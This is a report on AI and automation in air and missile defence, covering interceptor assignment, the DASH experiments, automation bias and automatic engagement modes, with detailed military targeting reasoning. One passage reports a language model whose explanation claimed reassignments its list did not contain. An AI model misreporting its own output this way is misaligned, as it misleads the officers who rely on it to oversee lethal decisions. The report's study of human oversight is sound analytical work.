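| Result of the first two shots | Chance | Use of the third interceptor | Expected loss in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
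| Both destroyed | 49% | Kept | 0 |
| Only A survives | 21% | Fired at A | 3 |
| Only B survives | 21% | Fired at B | 1.2 |
| Both survive | 9% | Fired at A | 7 |

Weighting these by their probabilities gives an expected loss of about 1.51, compared with 2.1 for firing all three at once. In nearly half of cases, the defenders also have an interceptor left. If they had time to check the result of each shot before firing the next, they could start with A alone and reduce the expected loss to about 1.13.

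Checking the result before firing again takes time, however. In the time budget for the cruise missile, allowing for a second shot cut the time to decide from 34 seconds to 21. The crew must also judge the result correctly. If they mistake debris for a surviving missile, they will waste the third interceptor, and if they mistake a damaged missile for a destroyed one, they may let it through.

Norkin also points out that firing one interceptor at a time until the target is hit uses fewer interceptors on average than firing a volley. If each shot has a 0.7 chance of destroying the target and the limit is three shots, both methods destroy it 97.3% of the time, but firing one at a time uses about 1.4 interceptors on average, compared with three for the volley.

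Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, studied a defender who fires a fixed number of interceptors in each round and then learns which threats have survived. They compared three aims: destroying all the threats as quickly as possible, maximising the chance of destroying them all by a deadline, and minimising the shots wasted on threats that another interceptor has already destroyed. They proved that the simplest rule they tested, spreading fire evenly over the surviving threats, is optimal for all three aims if the threats are equally hard to hit or the defender fires only two interceptors per round.

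When the threats differed, rules that accounted for each threat's difficulty did better than spreading interceptors evenly. In tests with two to seven threats, spreading them evenly fell short of the optimum by up to 15% on average, while the best rule for each aim stayed within about 1%. With 10 to 30 threats, the optimum took too long to compute, so the researchers could only compare the rules with one another. Spreading interceptors evenly still has a practical advantage against an unfamiliar weapon because it requires no estimate of the chance of a hit.

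Chen and colleagues' model leaves out some of a commander's choices. In it, all threats count equally, the check after each round is always correct, and the defender must fire the full number of interceptors every time. A real commander may want to save some for the next raid.

### Tests of newer methods

Researchers have also tried scoring systems, machine learning and language models. They ran all the tests described here in computer simulations, with no crew on duty.

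Starý and colleagues, at the Czech University of Defence, score every possible pairing of a weapon with a threat. The score is a weighted sum of the chance of interception, the time remaining and cost efficiency. A user sets the weights by choosing a "tactical profile". Cost efficiency counts for 10% in the aggressive profile and 40% in the sustainable one. Each simulated raid had 20 threats, from small drones to a ballistic missile, and 15 weapons that could each fire once. Over 150 runs with the balanced profile, weapons assigned by score destroyed an average of 6.54 threats, compared with 5.91 when weapons were assigned to the closest threat first. This was a 10.7% improvement, but on average more than 13 of the 20 threats still got through.

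The improvement is also hard to interpret, because a small drone and a ballistic missile each count as one kill. In Starý and colleagues' equations, a high threat coefficient lowers the chance of interception, which lowers the score. The method therefore gives a dangerous threat less priority than an easy one, other things being equal. The average time to spare rose from 208 to 478 seconds, which could mean the method chose more slow drones and fewer fast missiles. A test that measured damage instead of kills might give a different result.

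*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) measured the damage from simulated drone raids when a trained program assigned the weapons. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score and gradually changes its behaviour to score higher. This program chose which drone each of four weapons should aim at as 50 drones attacked three zones. It lost points whenever a drone hit a zone, in proportion to the drone's explosive power and the zone's value. After 80 million training steps, Palmas tested it in 500 simulated raids. Average damage was 40.7% of the possible maximum, compared with 52.1% for a hand-written rule. The weapons spent 67% of their time locked on to a target, compared with 53% under the rule.

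The hand-written rule was a fairly weak baseline because it ranked drones by explosive power and distance from the zones, ignoring where each drone was heading and which way each weapon was pointing. The trained program received the drones' recent positions, from which it could infer direction, and the angle of each weapon. Palmas did not compare it with software that re-optimises the assignments as the raid develops, so the result doesn't show that learning beats optimisation. The simulated drones were all hostile and followed fixed paths. Palmas proposes the program as an adviser to a human operator, but the simulated area was only 200 metres across and the drones could cross it in 7 to 20 seconds, which would leave an operator little time to approve each choice for four weapons.

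In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) of the German Aerospace Center used a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply, to assign interceptors to targets. They gave the model a written description of ten interceptors, ten incoming targets and three defended sites, and it replied with a list of assignments. In one simulated scenario, the interceptors destroyed all ten targets before any reached a site. Three conventional approaches, including the Hungarian method of 1955, performed about equally well.

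This is weak evidence that the language model added anything. The system could take its starting assignment from the Hungarian method, and the model was instructed to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better. In a sample reply in the paper, the model repeated the previous list exactly but wrote that two interceptors had new targets, so an officer who read only the explanation would misunderstand the plan. Each reply took one to two seconds, during which a cruise missile at 250 metres per second travels 250 to 500 metres. The model was GPT-4o mini, which is small and old by current standards, so a newer one might do better in a harder scenario where the conventional methods struggle.

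*Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) describes another new method, whose main benefit is that it needs no central computer that an enemy could destroy or cut off. Each unit calculates how much each of its weapons would reduce the total loss and sends these figures to the others as bids. All the units then accept the best bids, provided no two affect the same target. Accepting several bids at once takes fewer rounds of messages, which reduces delay and leaves fewer radio transmissions for an enemy to locate.

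Mammadov and colleagues tested the method on 100 random problems with up to 30 targets, and it found better assignments than two other distributed methods. The researchers acknowledge that one of those was at a disadvantage because it could assign only one weapon to each target. On another 100 problems, small enough to check every possible plan, the method came very close to the best plan within one or two rounds. The published procedure waits for bids from every unit, so engineers would have to decide what happens when jamming blocks a message.

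### What the values mean and what the formula leaves out

Someone has to choose Vᵢ, because no sensor can measure it. Palmas set the values of the three zones at 2, 5 and 10, and Autenrieb and Ostermann gave their sites priorities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. In a real system, these numbers would express a judgement about what most needs protecting, and they can determine who goes undefended. In the example with three interceptors, B receives one as long as its value is above 0.9. If a planner rates B at 0.8, perhaps because it is heading for a village rather than a base, the best plan is to fire all three at A.

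When values are hard to estimate, Norkin suggests maximising the chance of stopping every attacker. Choosing this goal is also a judgement, because it leaves those values out. The chance of stopping both A and B is 63.7% whether the extra interceptor is assigned to A or B, so the software would rank the two plans equally, even though the expected loss is 2.10 under one and 3.36 under the other.

Planners must also decide whether to attach the values to the threats or to the sites they threaten. Suppose three missiles are heading for a depot worth 10 and one for a radar worth 8. The defenders have two interceptors that never miss, and one missile is enough to destroy either site. If each missile carries the value of its target, the software assigns both interceptors to missiles heading for the depot. The remaining two missiles destroy the depot and the radar. If the values are attached to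 the sites, the software gives up the depot and saves the radar. Naeem and colleagues call this a preferential strategy and warn that it is very sensitive to uncertain data. If the software is wrong about where the missiles are heading, it may abandon a site that the defenders could have saved.

The formula also assumes that every threat on the list is hostile. If a classification error puts an airliner there, the software will assign interceptors to it and count its destruction as a success. One remedy is to fix xᵢⱼ at zero for every track that the crew has not identified as hostile, which matches the "weapons tight" status. Another is to include the chance of a mistake. If h is the probability that a track is hostile and H is the harm of shooting down an innocent aircraft, firing reduces the expected loss only when:

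h × V > (1 − h) × H

If V is 10 and H is 100, h must be above about 91%. This calculation is only as reliable as the probability used in it, and H is another human judgement.

The calculation needs a separate term for debris, because an interception over a city can injure people on the ground. Suppose the expected harm from debris is 1.5 for each shot at A. The second shot at A then saves a net 0.6, less than the 0.84 from a second shot at B, so the third interceptor should go to B. Norkin's model can also include a cost for each weapon fired, which planners could use to preserve stocks for later raids. If that cost is 2.5 and debris is ignored, the best plan in the example fires one interceptor at each missile and keeps the third. Planners have to enter these values before a raid, since a crew with 34 seconds to decide can't work out what debris would do in each district.

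## Do commanders decide better with AI support?

Software can assign interceptors in well under a second, but in decision support a person still has to accept, change or reject the result. Whether the software improves that person's decisions depends on how good its advice is and how they respond when it is wrong. Since 2025 the U.S. Air Force has tested such tools with serving battle staff, mostly on planning problems that take people many minutes. Evidence about how people respond to wrong advice comes mainly from laboratory experiments, few of them with military participants.

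### The DASH experiments

DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) is a series of two-week events in Las Vegas. Software teams, most of them from private companies, each build a tool for one step in the job of an air battle manager, who directs aircraft and weapons from a control centre. Crews then work through simulated combat with and without the tools.

DASH 1, in April 2025, covered the early step of working out what can be done about an object, such as attacking it or, if friendly, resupplying it. American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario unaided, then a similar one with the software. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, the Air Force's initial analysis found that the staff decided seven times faster with the software, handled twice as many problems and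 produced three times as many valid solutions. The software made errors about as often as people did. Since the staff used the software in their second run, practice may explain part of the gain.

In DASH 2, in July 2025, the tools had to choose the best available weapon for an already identified target. Six companies and one Air Force team took part. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes 45-minute simulations in which the crews mainly ran attacks into enemy territory. Their available weapons included THAAD missile batteries and Navy destroyers. One battle manager said a task took about 10 minutes without the software. With it, the crew received a ranked list of options, often with reasons.

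The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that AI tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as human teams, and achieved accuracy "on par with human performance". Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to read those for a single problem, so in practice the crew depends on the software's ranking.

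Days later, Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the experiments, gave a more cautious account. He said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds and the staff produced three in about 16 minutes, but some of the software's plans would not have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) notes that the errors were subtle, which makes them harder to catch. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude described a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. He blamed the errors on the two-week development time and expected later versions to do better.

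The two accounts are compatible, because "on par" compares the two sides without measuring how good either was. One company's tool gave valid recommendations only about 70% of the time, although Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, said that a single correction would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, if errors are independent, all the recommendations in a list of three would be valid only about a third of the time. The speed figures are harder to reconcile. Ohlund said the software was 16 times faster, while Claude's times imply that it was 120 times faster. They may have been counting different stages of the work.

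British operators joined the Americans and Canadians for DASH 3 in autumn 2025. The task was to plan whole courses of action, including supporting aircraft, fuel, timing and routes. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the software produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

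This comparison is between the best tool from seven teams and typical human performance. Henley does not report the other tools' results, the number of operators or the rules for judging a plan valid. A team that needs 19 minutes per plan can finish about three in an hour, so the 48% may be based on a small number of plans.

Ohlund listed several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no background in electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company with the 97% tool had reformatted all of it for its software. The weapons data were unclassified approximations. No tool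 was ready for operational use, and producing a course of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

Weather also played a limited part. Organisers added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield, so the 97% is weak evidence that the tools had stopped making the kind of error Claude described after DASH 2.

The low human score also matters for supervision, because staff who don't know enough about electronic warfare to write a valid plan may miss flaws in the software's plan. After DASH 2, a sergeant told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems.

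In May 2026, the Air Force linked three tools so that the output of one became the input of the next. A captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now complete five or six in that time. Analysts were still working on the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* appeared. Linking tools can also compound their mistakes. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and nobody corrects errors between them, the chain is right about 73% of the time. A later experiment changed the rules of engagement mid-scenario, which is closer to real operations, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no accuracy figures for it.

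### From planning to air defence under attack

DASH 2 comes closest to air defence, because choosing a weapon for a target is another form of the assignment problem. But its crews were mainly attacking, and their targets had already been identified. An air defence crew first has to decide whether a track is hostile, perhaps while the enemy is jamming its radars and sending decoys. The published accounts of DASH mention no opponent who tried to deceive the software.

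The time available also differs. A tool that answers in eight seconds would leave 26 of the 34 seconds in the cruise missile example, but one that needs most of a minute would deliver its plan too late. Tools like those in DASH 3 are better suited to the hours before a raid, when staff decide where to place launchers and which areas fighters should patrol.

DASH 1 compared what staff achieved with and without AI support, but the best-known figures from DASH 2 and DASH 3 measure the plans the software proposed, not how often officers picked a good plan or rejected a bad one. The experiments are good evidence that software can search combinations of weapons and aircraft much faster than people can, but fairly weak evidence that commanders decide better as a result.

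### Kalkar Sky 2022

*Navigating the Realm of Artificial Intelligence in AirC2* (Meeuwissen, 2025) describes a NATO study of AI in air planning, led by the German Air Force. Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters responsible for the alliance's future capabilities, began the study in late 2017. Observers at a 2019 exercise collected data on where an air headquarters had most difficulty. Planning large offensive formations caused the highest workload, so the study concentrated on that. The Bundeswehr University in Munich supplied software, trained on thousands of practice scenarios, that matches aircraft and weapons to targets and plans their routes.

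In February 2022, the German air headquarters used the software in Kalkar Sky, a computer-assisted exercise that certified the headquarters for NATO's high-readiness force. The software and human planners worked from the same data, and the commander could choose between their plans. The software could produce a limited plan within 30 seconds, and planners could then add details such as timings.

The software dealt only with known targets and ignored night and weather, and the exercise could not evaluate defensive fighter operations in detail. Meeuwissen calls the test successful but very small in scale, and he gives no measure of how good the plans were. The test is therefore evidence about speed in offensive planning. Even in offensive planning, faster software can save only part of the 72 hours NATO takes to prepare its daily order to its air units, because the units need some of that time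 as notice.

The German Air Force then looked for NATO partners to continue the work, and the team presented its results at a NATO event in Dresden in March 2024. By May 2025 no further steps were planned. Some allies have since gained experience through the American series. Canada and the United Kingdom supplied operators for DASH 3, and four allied nations watched the May 2026 experiment, according to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*.

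### What people do when the advice is wrong

Automation bias can lead a person to follow wrong advice, or to miss something because the software raised no alarm. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had taken the same test in nine countries in 2022. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

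In the easier rounds, where participants could check the features against a guide, the cadets changed their answer to follow wrong advice in 3.9% of the trials with AI advice, compared with 9% for the public. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the figures were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for practice scores and background.

The cadets had scored 77% in practice and the public 52%, which is hardly better than guessing between two answers. The researchers adjusted for these scores, but they did not randomly assign people to military training, so they cannot tell how much of the difference between the groups was due to the training. The cadets also took the test three years after the public, when more people had used AI.

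Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. This is doubtful because the researchers seem to have included people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who had nothing to change. They counted 2,108 trials, close to the total of about 2,080 trials with AI advice expected from 938 people, five easier rounds and AI advice in four of the nine conditions. If they did include these people, the 45% greatly overstates aversion. The 8.3% and 18.2% would also understate how often wrong advice overturns a correct answer, because some of the participants counted were already wrong before they saw the advice.

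Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much greater deference. In their first experiment, 135 people each carried out 12 simulated drone missions. They watched eight images flash past, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then returned without its mark, and they had to recall whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A humanlike robot, which had told them it could make mistakes, agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed.

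These percentages are not directly comparable with those for the cadets, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements. The difference may still be real, because participants could check the advice against the picture in the easier aircraft rounds but had only a faint memory to rely on in the drone task. An officer who sees only a "hostile" label is closer to the situation in the drone task.

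In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), researchers describe their study of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, who rated how worrying ten past intensive-care cases were, with and without an AI's prediction of an emergency. The participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than unaided when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

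An average can hide such failures. If advice improves performance by 60% in 95 cases out of 100 and worsens it by 108% in the other five, average performance still rises by about half, even though in air defence one of those five cases could involve an airliner.

Experience does not reliably protect people from relying too much on automation. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified airport screeners followed an automated aid more often than novices did, although the analysis included only 12 screeners. Following the aid more often can be sensible if the aid is good. However, *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) describes an earlier command-and-control experiment in which failures reduced accuracy more when the automation was usually reliable. The reduction was greatest when the software recommended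 decisions instead of only supplying information.

Crews on night watch may be even more vulnerable because they are tired. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, participants looked for undersea threats with and without automatic cues. The cues did not improve performance even when people were alert, and tired participants became more confident in their false alarms.

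### Do better displays and training help?

*Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (2014) tested the effect of showing uncertainty to operators in an air defence task. In the study, 22 experienced air traffic operators identified and prioritised tracks. One group's display showed how accurate the sensor data were, how uncertain each position was and how good each track was on a scale from 0 to 1. That group needed fewer attempts to reach a final identification and was no slower, but it labelled more tracks hostile or suspect and was not measurably more accurate.

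The study suggests that experts assume the worst when they see uncertainty and safety is at stake. An air defence crew that did the same could fire on more harmless aircraft. The operators had a few minutes for each decision. A study with 22 people could also easily miss a moderate change in accuracy.

What people are told about a system's testing can also influence them, whether or not it is informative. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust. In the experiment, however, the "extensively tested" advice was no more likely to be right. People who pay attention to such labels could therefore be the most influenced by a misleading one.

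Giving reasons for an AI's output has had mixed results. In DASH 2, reasons gave battle managers more confidence, which helps only if the recommendations are sound. In the nursing study, marking the patient data relevant to each case did not significantly change the effect of the AI's predictions, good or bad. A written explanation may also not match the plan, as in the German Aerospace Center's test of a language model. Reasons are probably most useful when an officer can check them quickly. An officer can confirm "no reply to the identification query" on another display, while "matches hostile behaviour" adds very little to the label.

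Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the advice is meant to make them think first. Participants did this in both the cadet and the drone experiments, but in the drone experiment they still gave way to the advice most of the time. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so the size of any benefit is unknown. The method also takes time that the crew may not have. People can also become attached to their first answer. The Navy personnel whom Liebhaber and Feher studied sometimes explained away evidence that didn't fit their first guess.

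The evidence for training with deliberate errors is indirect. In the earlier command-and-control experiment, people did poorly when the automation first failed, and the 2024 account suggests that they could improve as they adjusted how much they relied on it. That first failure would be better met in a simulator. If software makes one serious mistake in 1,000 recommendations and an operator sees 20 recommendations per shift, the operator will see a mistake about once in 50 shifts. In training, an instructor could insert two per shift, though too many might teach crews to reject good advice. A proper trial would randomly assign crews to training with or without inserted errors, then measure how they respond to both wrong and correct advice.

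### Is approval within a few seconds a real check?

A person's approval adds protection only if that person is more likely to reject a wrong recommendation than a right one. Suppose software recommends 100 engagements, five of them against harmless aircraft.

| What the officer does | Wrong engagements stopped | Right engagements blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 5 | 0 of 95 |
| Rejects one in five at random | 1 of 5 | 19 of 95 |
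| Checks other evidence, and rejects 80% of wrong and 5% of right recommendations | 4 of 5 | about 5 of 95 |

The first officer is formally in the loop but prevents no mistakes. The second may look like an active supervisor because he rejects many recommendations, but he weakens the defence far more than he protects harmless aircraft.

In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), researchers estimated the hit and false-alarm rates of 18 valid participants at four levels of workload in a simulated threat-evaluation task. They used the results to decide which cases the software should refer to a person. Air defence commanders could measure these rates for their own crews to find out how many tracks an officer can check before approval becomes a formality.

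If four missiles arrive together and the software takes eight seconds, the officer has 6.5 seconds for each. That may be long enough. The cadets had about as long to identify an aircraft and resisted most of the wrong advice that followed. Participants in the drone experiment could study the final image for as long as they liked and still deferred to a robot whose advice was random. A few seconds may be enough to answer one narrow question, such as whether a track is following a civil air route, if independent evidence is already on the screen, but not to discover that a plan depends on an infrared seeker and that the target is behind cloud.

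Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that placing a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security, and that human intervention sometimes makes things worse. She cites Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer controls the aircraft more safely. The example supports her point for well-understood tasks, which engineers can test many times under similar conditions, but an unidentified aircraft may behave unlike anything in the test data.

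The choices an officer sees matter as much as the time available to decide. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund uses "on the loop" to mean that the computer makes and prioritises all the recommendations and the human "will then just make some final decisions". This definition is looser than the usual one, and it allows the officer to reject every plan on the list. But with only seconds left, the officer is unlikely to think of a better plan that the software left out.

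## What is a pre-defined autonomous response, and where is one already used?

In a pre-defined autonomous response, people set conditions in advance, a commander activates the mode, and the system starts a countermeasure by itself when a track meets those conditions. This allows a response when even a few seconds for approval would be too long. A human crew under "weapons free" also acts on a decision that somebody made hours before, but the crew can hold fire when something looks odd. An automatic system can only apply its conditions, so whoever writes them has to anticipate the odd cases.

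### Setting the conditions

The conditions usually cover the area, the track's speed and heading, its identification status, the period in which the rule applies and the countermeasure it permits. Here is an illustrative rule for a base under rocket fire:

Until 06:00, and only while the base commander has the mode switched on, launch one interceptor at any track that

- is within 15 km of the base, measured on the map;
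- is flying faster than 300 metres per second;
- is on a course that leads to or over the base; and
- has given no friendly reply and has no friendly or neutral label from the crew.

For any other approaching track, sound an alert and do nothing else.

| | Incoming rocket | Stray drone | Airliner with a failed transponder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 15 km? | Yes (8 km) | Yes (3 km) | Yes (12 km) |
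| Faster than 300 m/s? | Yes (500 m/s) | No (40 m/s) | No (230 m/s) |
| Course leads to or over the base? | Yes | Yes | Yes, at a height of 10 km |
| No friendly reply or label? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time until it arrives | 16 s | 75 s | 52 s |
| Response | Launch | Alert | Alert |

The system fires at the rocket without requesting human approval. An officer has 75 seconds to find out whether the drone is carrying explosives or is a friendly one that has strayed off course. The airliner meets every condition except the one for speed.

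Suppose the commander wants the rule to stop cruise missiles flying at 250 metres per second and lowers the minimum speed to 200. The airliner then meets all four conditions, and the system fires at it. Planners could write a separate rule for cruise missiles that applies only below 1,000 metres. This would spare the airliner, but not a friendly fighter returning low at 240 metres per second with a broken transponder. They could protect the fighter with a corridor in which the system never fires, but an enemy who discovered it could send missiles along it.

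The rule also needs a limit on the number of launches. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, published by the American think tank CNAS, warns that a fully autonomous weapon that began attacking friendly forces could continue until it ran out of ammunition, and that identical systems could all fail in the same way at once. If a radar fault created a series of false rocket tracks, the rule above could empty the launchers. The commander could require an officer to renew the mode after every four launches, but four would be too few against a real barrage of 20 rockets.

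Someone must also decide who may switch the mode on. *Battle Orders*, a set of U.S. Navy training slides hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, tells future captains to write down how much freedom the officer on watch has to release weapons. It also recommends "pre-planned responses" for readying weapons. People can carry out such responses without automation.

### Automatic modes in service

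Aegis, which links the radar and missiles on U.S. Navy warships, uses rules much like the one above. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, explains that the crew enters them as if-then "doctrine statements". These can set conditions on a track's range, bearing, altitude, course, speed, identity and reply to a coded query. The crew writes them for the threats it expects in a region and should revise them when the ship moves to another. When a track meets the conditions, Aegis can calculate how to hit it, select a weapon and launch without further human action.

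In practice, the Navy requires a person to decide before launch. It builds this step into the doctrine statements and also uses a key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch, which disables the missile launchers. Montgomery, a Navy commander, found in interviews that the Navy does this because operators considered the use of lethal force to be the captain's responsibility and did not trust Aegis enough to let it fire under supervision alone. The distrust came partly from not understanding how the doctrine statements interact, and partly from knowing that weather and coastlines can produce false radar contacts or hide real ones. Montgomery argues that relying on human approval is becoming more dangerous as supersonic anti-ship missiles spread.

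Phalanx is a radar-guided 20 mm gun that defends a ship against missiles that have got past its other defences. It went into production in 1978. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* lists the functions the gun performs automatically, from search and threat evaluation to firing, checking the result and ceasing fire. In manual mode, the system recommends firing and the operator fires the gun, while in automatic mode the system fires by itself. The operator's main decision is whether to turn on automatic mode, because there is hardly any time to intervene afterwards. A missile 2 km away travelling at 300 metres per second arrives in less than seven seconds.

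According to General Dynamics' *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* (2024), the gun holds 1,550 rounds and can fire 4,500 a minute. At that rate it would be empty after about 21 seconds of continuous fire, which limits how long a mistaken engagement can last. The automatic mode is also easier to accept at sea, where there are usually fewer bystanders than around a base on land.

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026), the system classifies and identifies tracks, sends the identification query and recommends what to do, and an operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system does everything itself. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that operators can still halt an automatic engagement before launch or abort the missile in flight. But he calls the mode "mostly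 an all-or-none" one, with few points at which operators can influence how the system chooses and engages targets.

Hawley is an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. An engineer at one of Patriot's main contractors told him that the automatic mode's engagement rules had come from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the air picture is more crowded and harder to interpret, and Hawley thinks it is much more likely than Safeguard to misidentify a track.

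Crews can also leave the system in automatic mode but keep the launchers on standby, which prevents it from firing. An order to bring the launchers to "ready" then has the same effect as an order to shoot. This easily overlooked effect contributed to a fatal accident in 2003.

Public sources disagree about how the Army uses Patriot now. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites an Army manual under which crews could engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but typically engaged ballistic missiles and radar-seeking missiles in automatic mode. The Congressional Research Service wrote in August 2026 that the Army no longer uses automatic mode because of past friendly-fire incidents, although the system still has it. Practice may have changed, or the newer account may overgeneralize. Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too complex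 and too brief for semi-automatic mode, so if the Army has given up automatic mode, it has probably accepted a higher risk that some missiles get through.

Israel's Iron Dome, which defends against rockets, has a "completely autonomous defensive mode", according to retired U.S. Air Force general Deptula (2023) in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. Deptula does not describe how the mode works.

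Some newer systems automate less. In May 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 10 military units are now equipped with a Ukrainian AI-powered turret* described a gun that detects and tracks small drones and calculates their flight paths. An operator confirms each engagement with one button. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Deploys AI-Powered Khyzhak Turret to Counter Fiber-Optic Drones on Front Line* calls it Khyzhak ("predator"), and Unmanned Airspace reports a range of up to 800 metres. A drone flying at 40 metres per second covers that distance in 20 seconds, so the operator can press the button in time but has very little time to question the engagement.

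Sky Sentinel, a larger Ukrainian turret, can apparently fire without an operator pressing the button. Its developers told reporters quoted by Kyiv Post that it detects, tracks and fires "all autonomously" once it receives radar data. The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) also describes autonomous engagement, and gives a price of $150,000 and a short range that bad weather can reduce further. These accounts describe what the turret can do, and a commander may still require approval before it fires.

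### When a learned classifier supplies a condition

The rocket rule relies mainly on simple measurements. An engineer can test its speed limit by entering one track at 299 metres per second and another at 301. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a U.S. advocacy group, notes in an April 2026 paper that Aegis and Patriot also run on if-then code, so engineers can trace why an input led to a launch. A learned classifier is much harder to check in this way.

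Suppose engineers replace the speed condition with "the classifier is at least 95% confident that this is a rocket". The objects that can trigger the rule now depend on the classifier's training data, and they may change whenever engineers retrain the model, even if nobody edits the rule. A commander who approved the wording last month may therefore be activating a rule that responds to different objects today.

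Simple measurements can also be wrong. Interference can create a track where there is no object, and that track can move fast enough to pass a speed test. Simple measurements also often fail to distinguish small drones from birds, which is a good reason to use a classifier in counter-drone weapons. The classifier's effect on safety depends on how engineers combine it with the other conditions.

For example, a set of measured conditions might wrongly accept one harmless track in 10,000 as a rocket and miss 2% of rockets, while a classifier wrongly accepts one in 100 and misses 5%. If their errors are independent, a system that fires only when both identify a rocket would launch at about one harmless track in a million and miss about 7% of rockets. A system that fires when either identifies a rocket would miss only 0.1% of rockets, but would launch at about one harmless track in 100.

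When the rule requires both, a classifier failure can weaken the defence but can't add a target that the measured conditions exclude. Such a rule is easier to test and approve than one that lets the classifier start an engagement alone. In a heavy attack, though, commanders may find 7% too high.

### Too many attacks and too few crews

In the first three weeks of September 2026, Russia launched 2,100 jet-propelled drones and 136 missiles at Ukraine, according to figures from Ukraine's prime minister reported in Military Times. That is about 100 jet drones a day. Officers could approve each engagement separately if the drones arrived evenly across the country, but if 30 reached one officer's area within two minutes, that officer would have four seconds to decide on each.

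Crews are scarce as well. Trevithick (2025) reports in *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter* that the U.S. Army calls its Patriot units its "most stressed force element". The Army has 15 active Patriot battalions and plans to add one a year from 2029 to 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service. Three operators typically run a unit whose radar can track more than 100 potential targets. Deptula adds that software does not suffer from stress or lack of sleep.

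However, automation may not solve the shortage. Hawley writes that the Army came to trust Patriot's automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War, then cut training and used less experienced crews. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever the rules require. After the 2003 accidents, a general asked how to keep operators alert through almost 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley thinks people are very bad at this kind of supervision. Automation may mean a unit needs fewer people at its screens, but those who remain need more training.

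The argument from speed is stronger, and some supporters of tighter rules accept it. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement, which is more specific than the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the current U.S. directive. The group would exempt time-critical defensive systems from this requirement.

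Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, head of the U.S. Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, made the military case for autonomous responses at a conference in August 2025. He expected drone swarms to become large enough to overwhelm current defences and said that enemies were using autonomy to evade them. In Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*, he describes a system that would identify the threat and then "auto-select the right interceptor or non-kinetic capability", such as a jammer. "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said.

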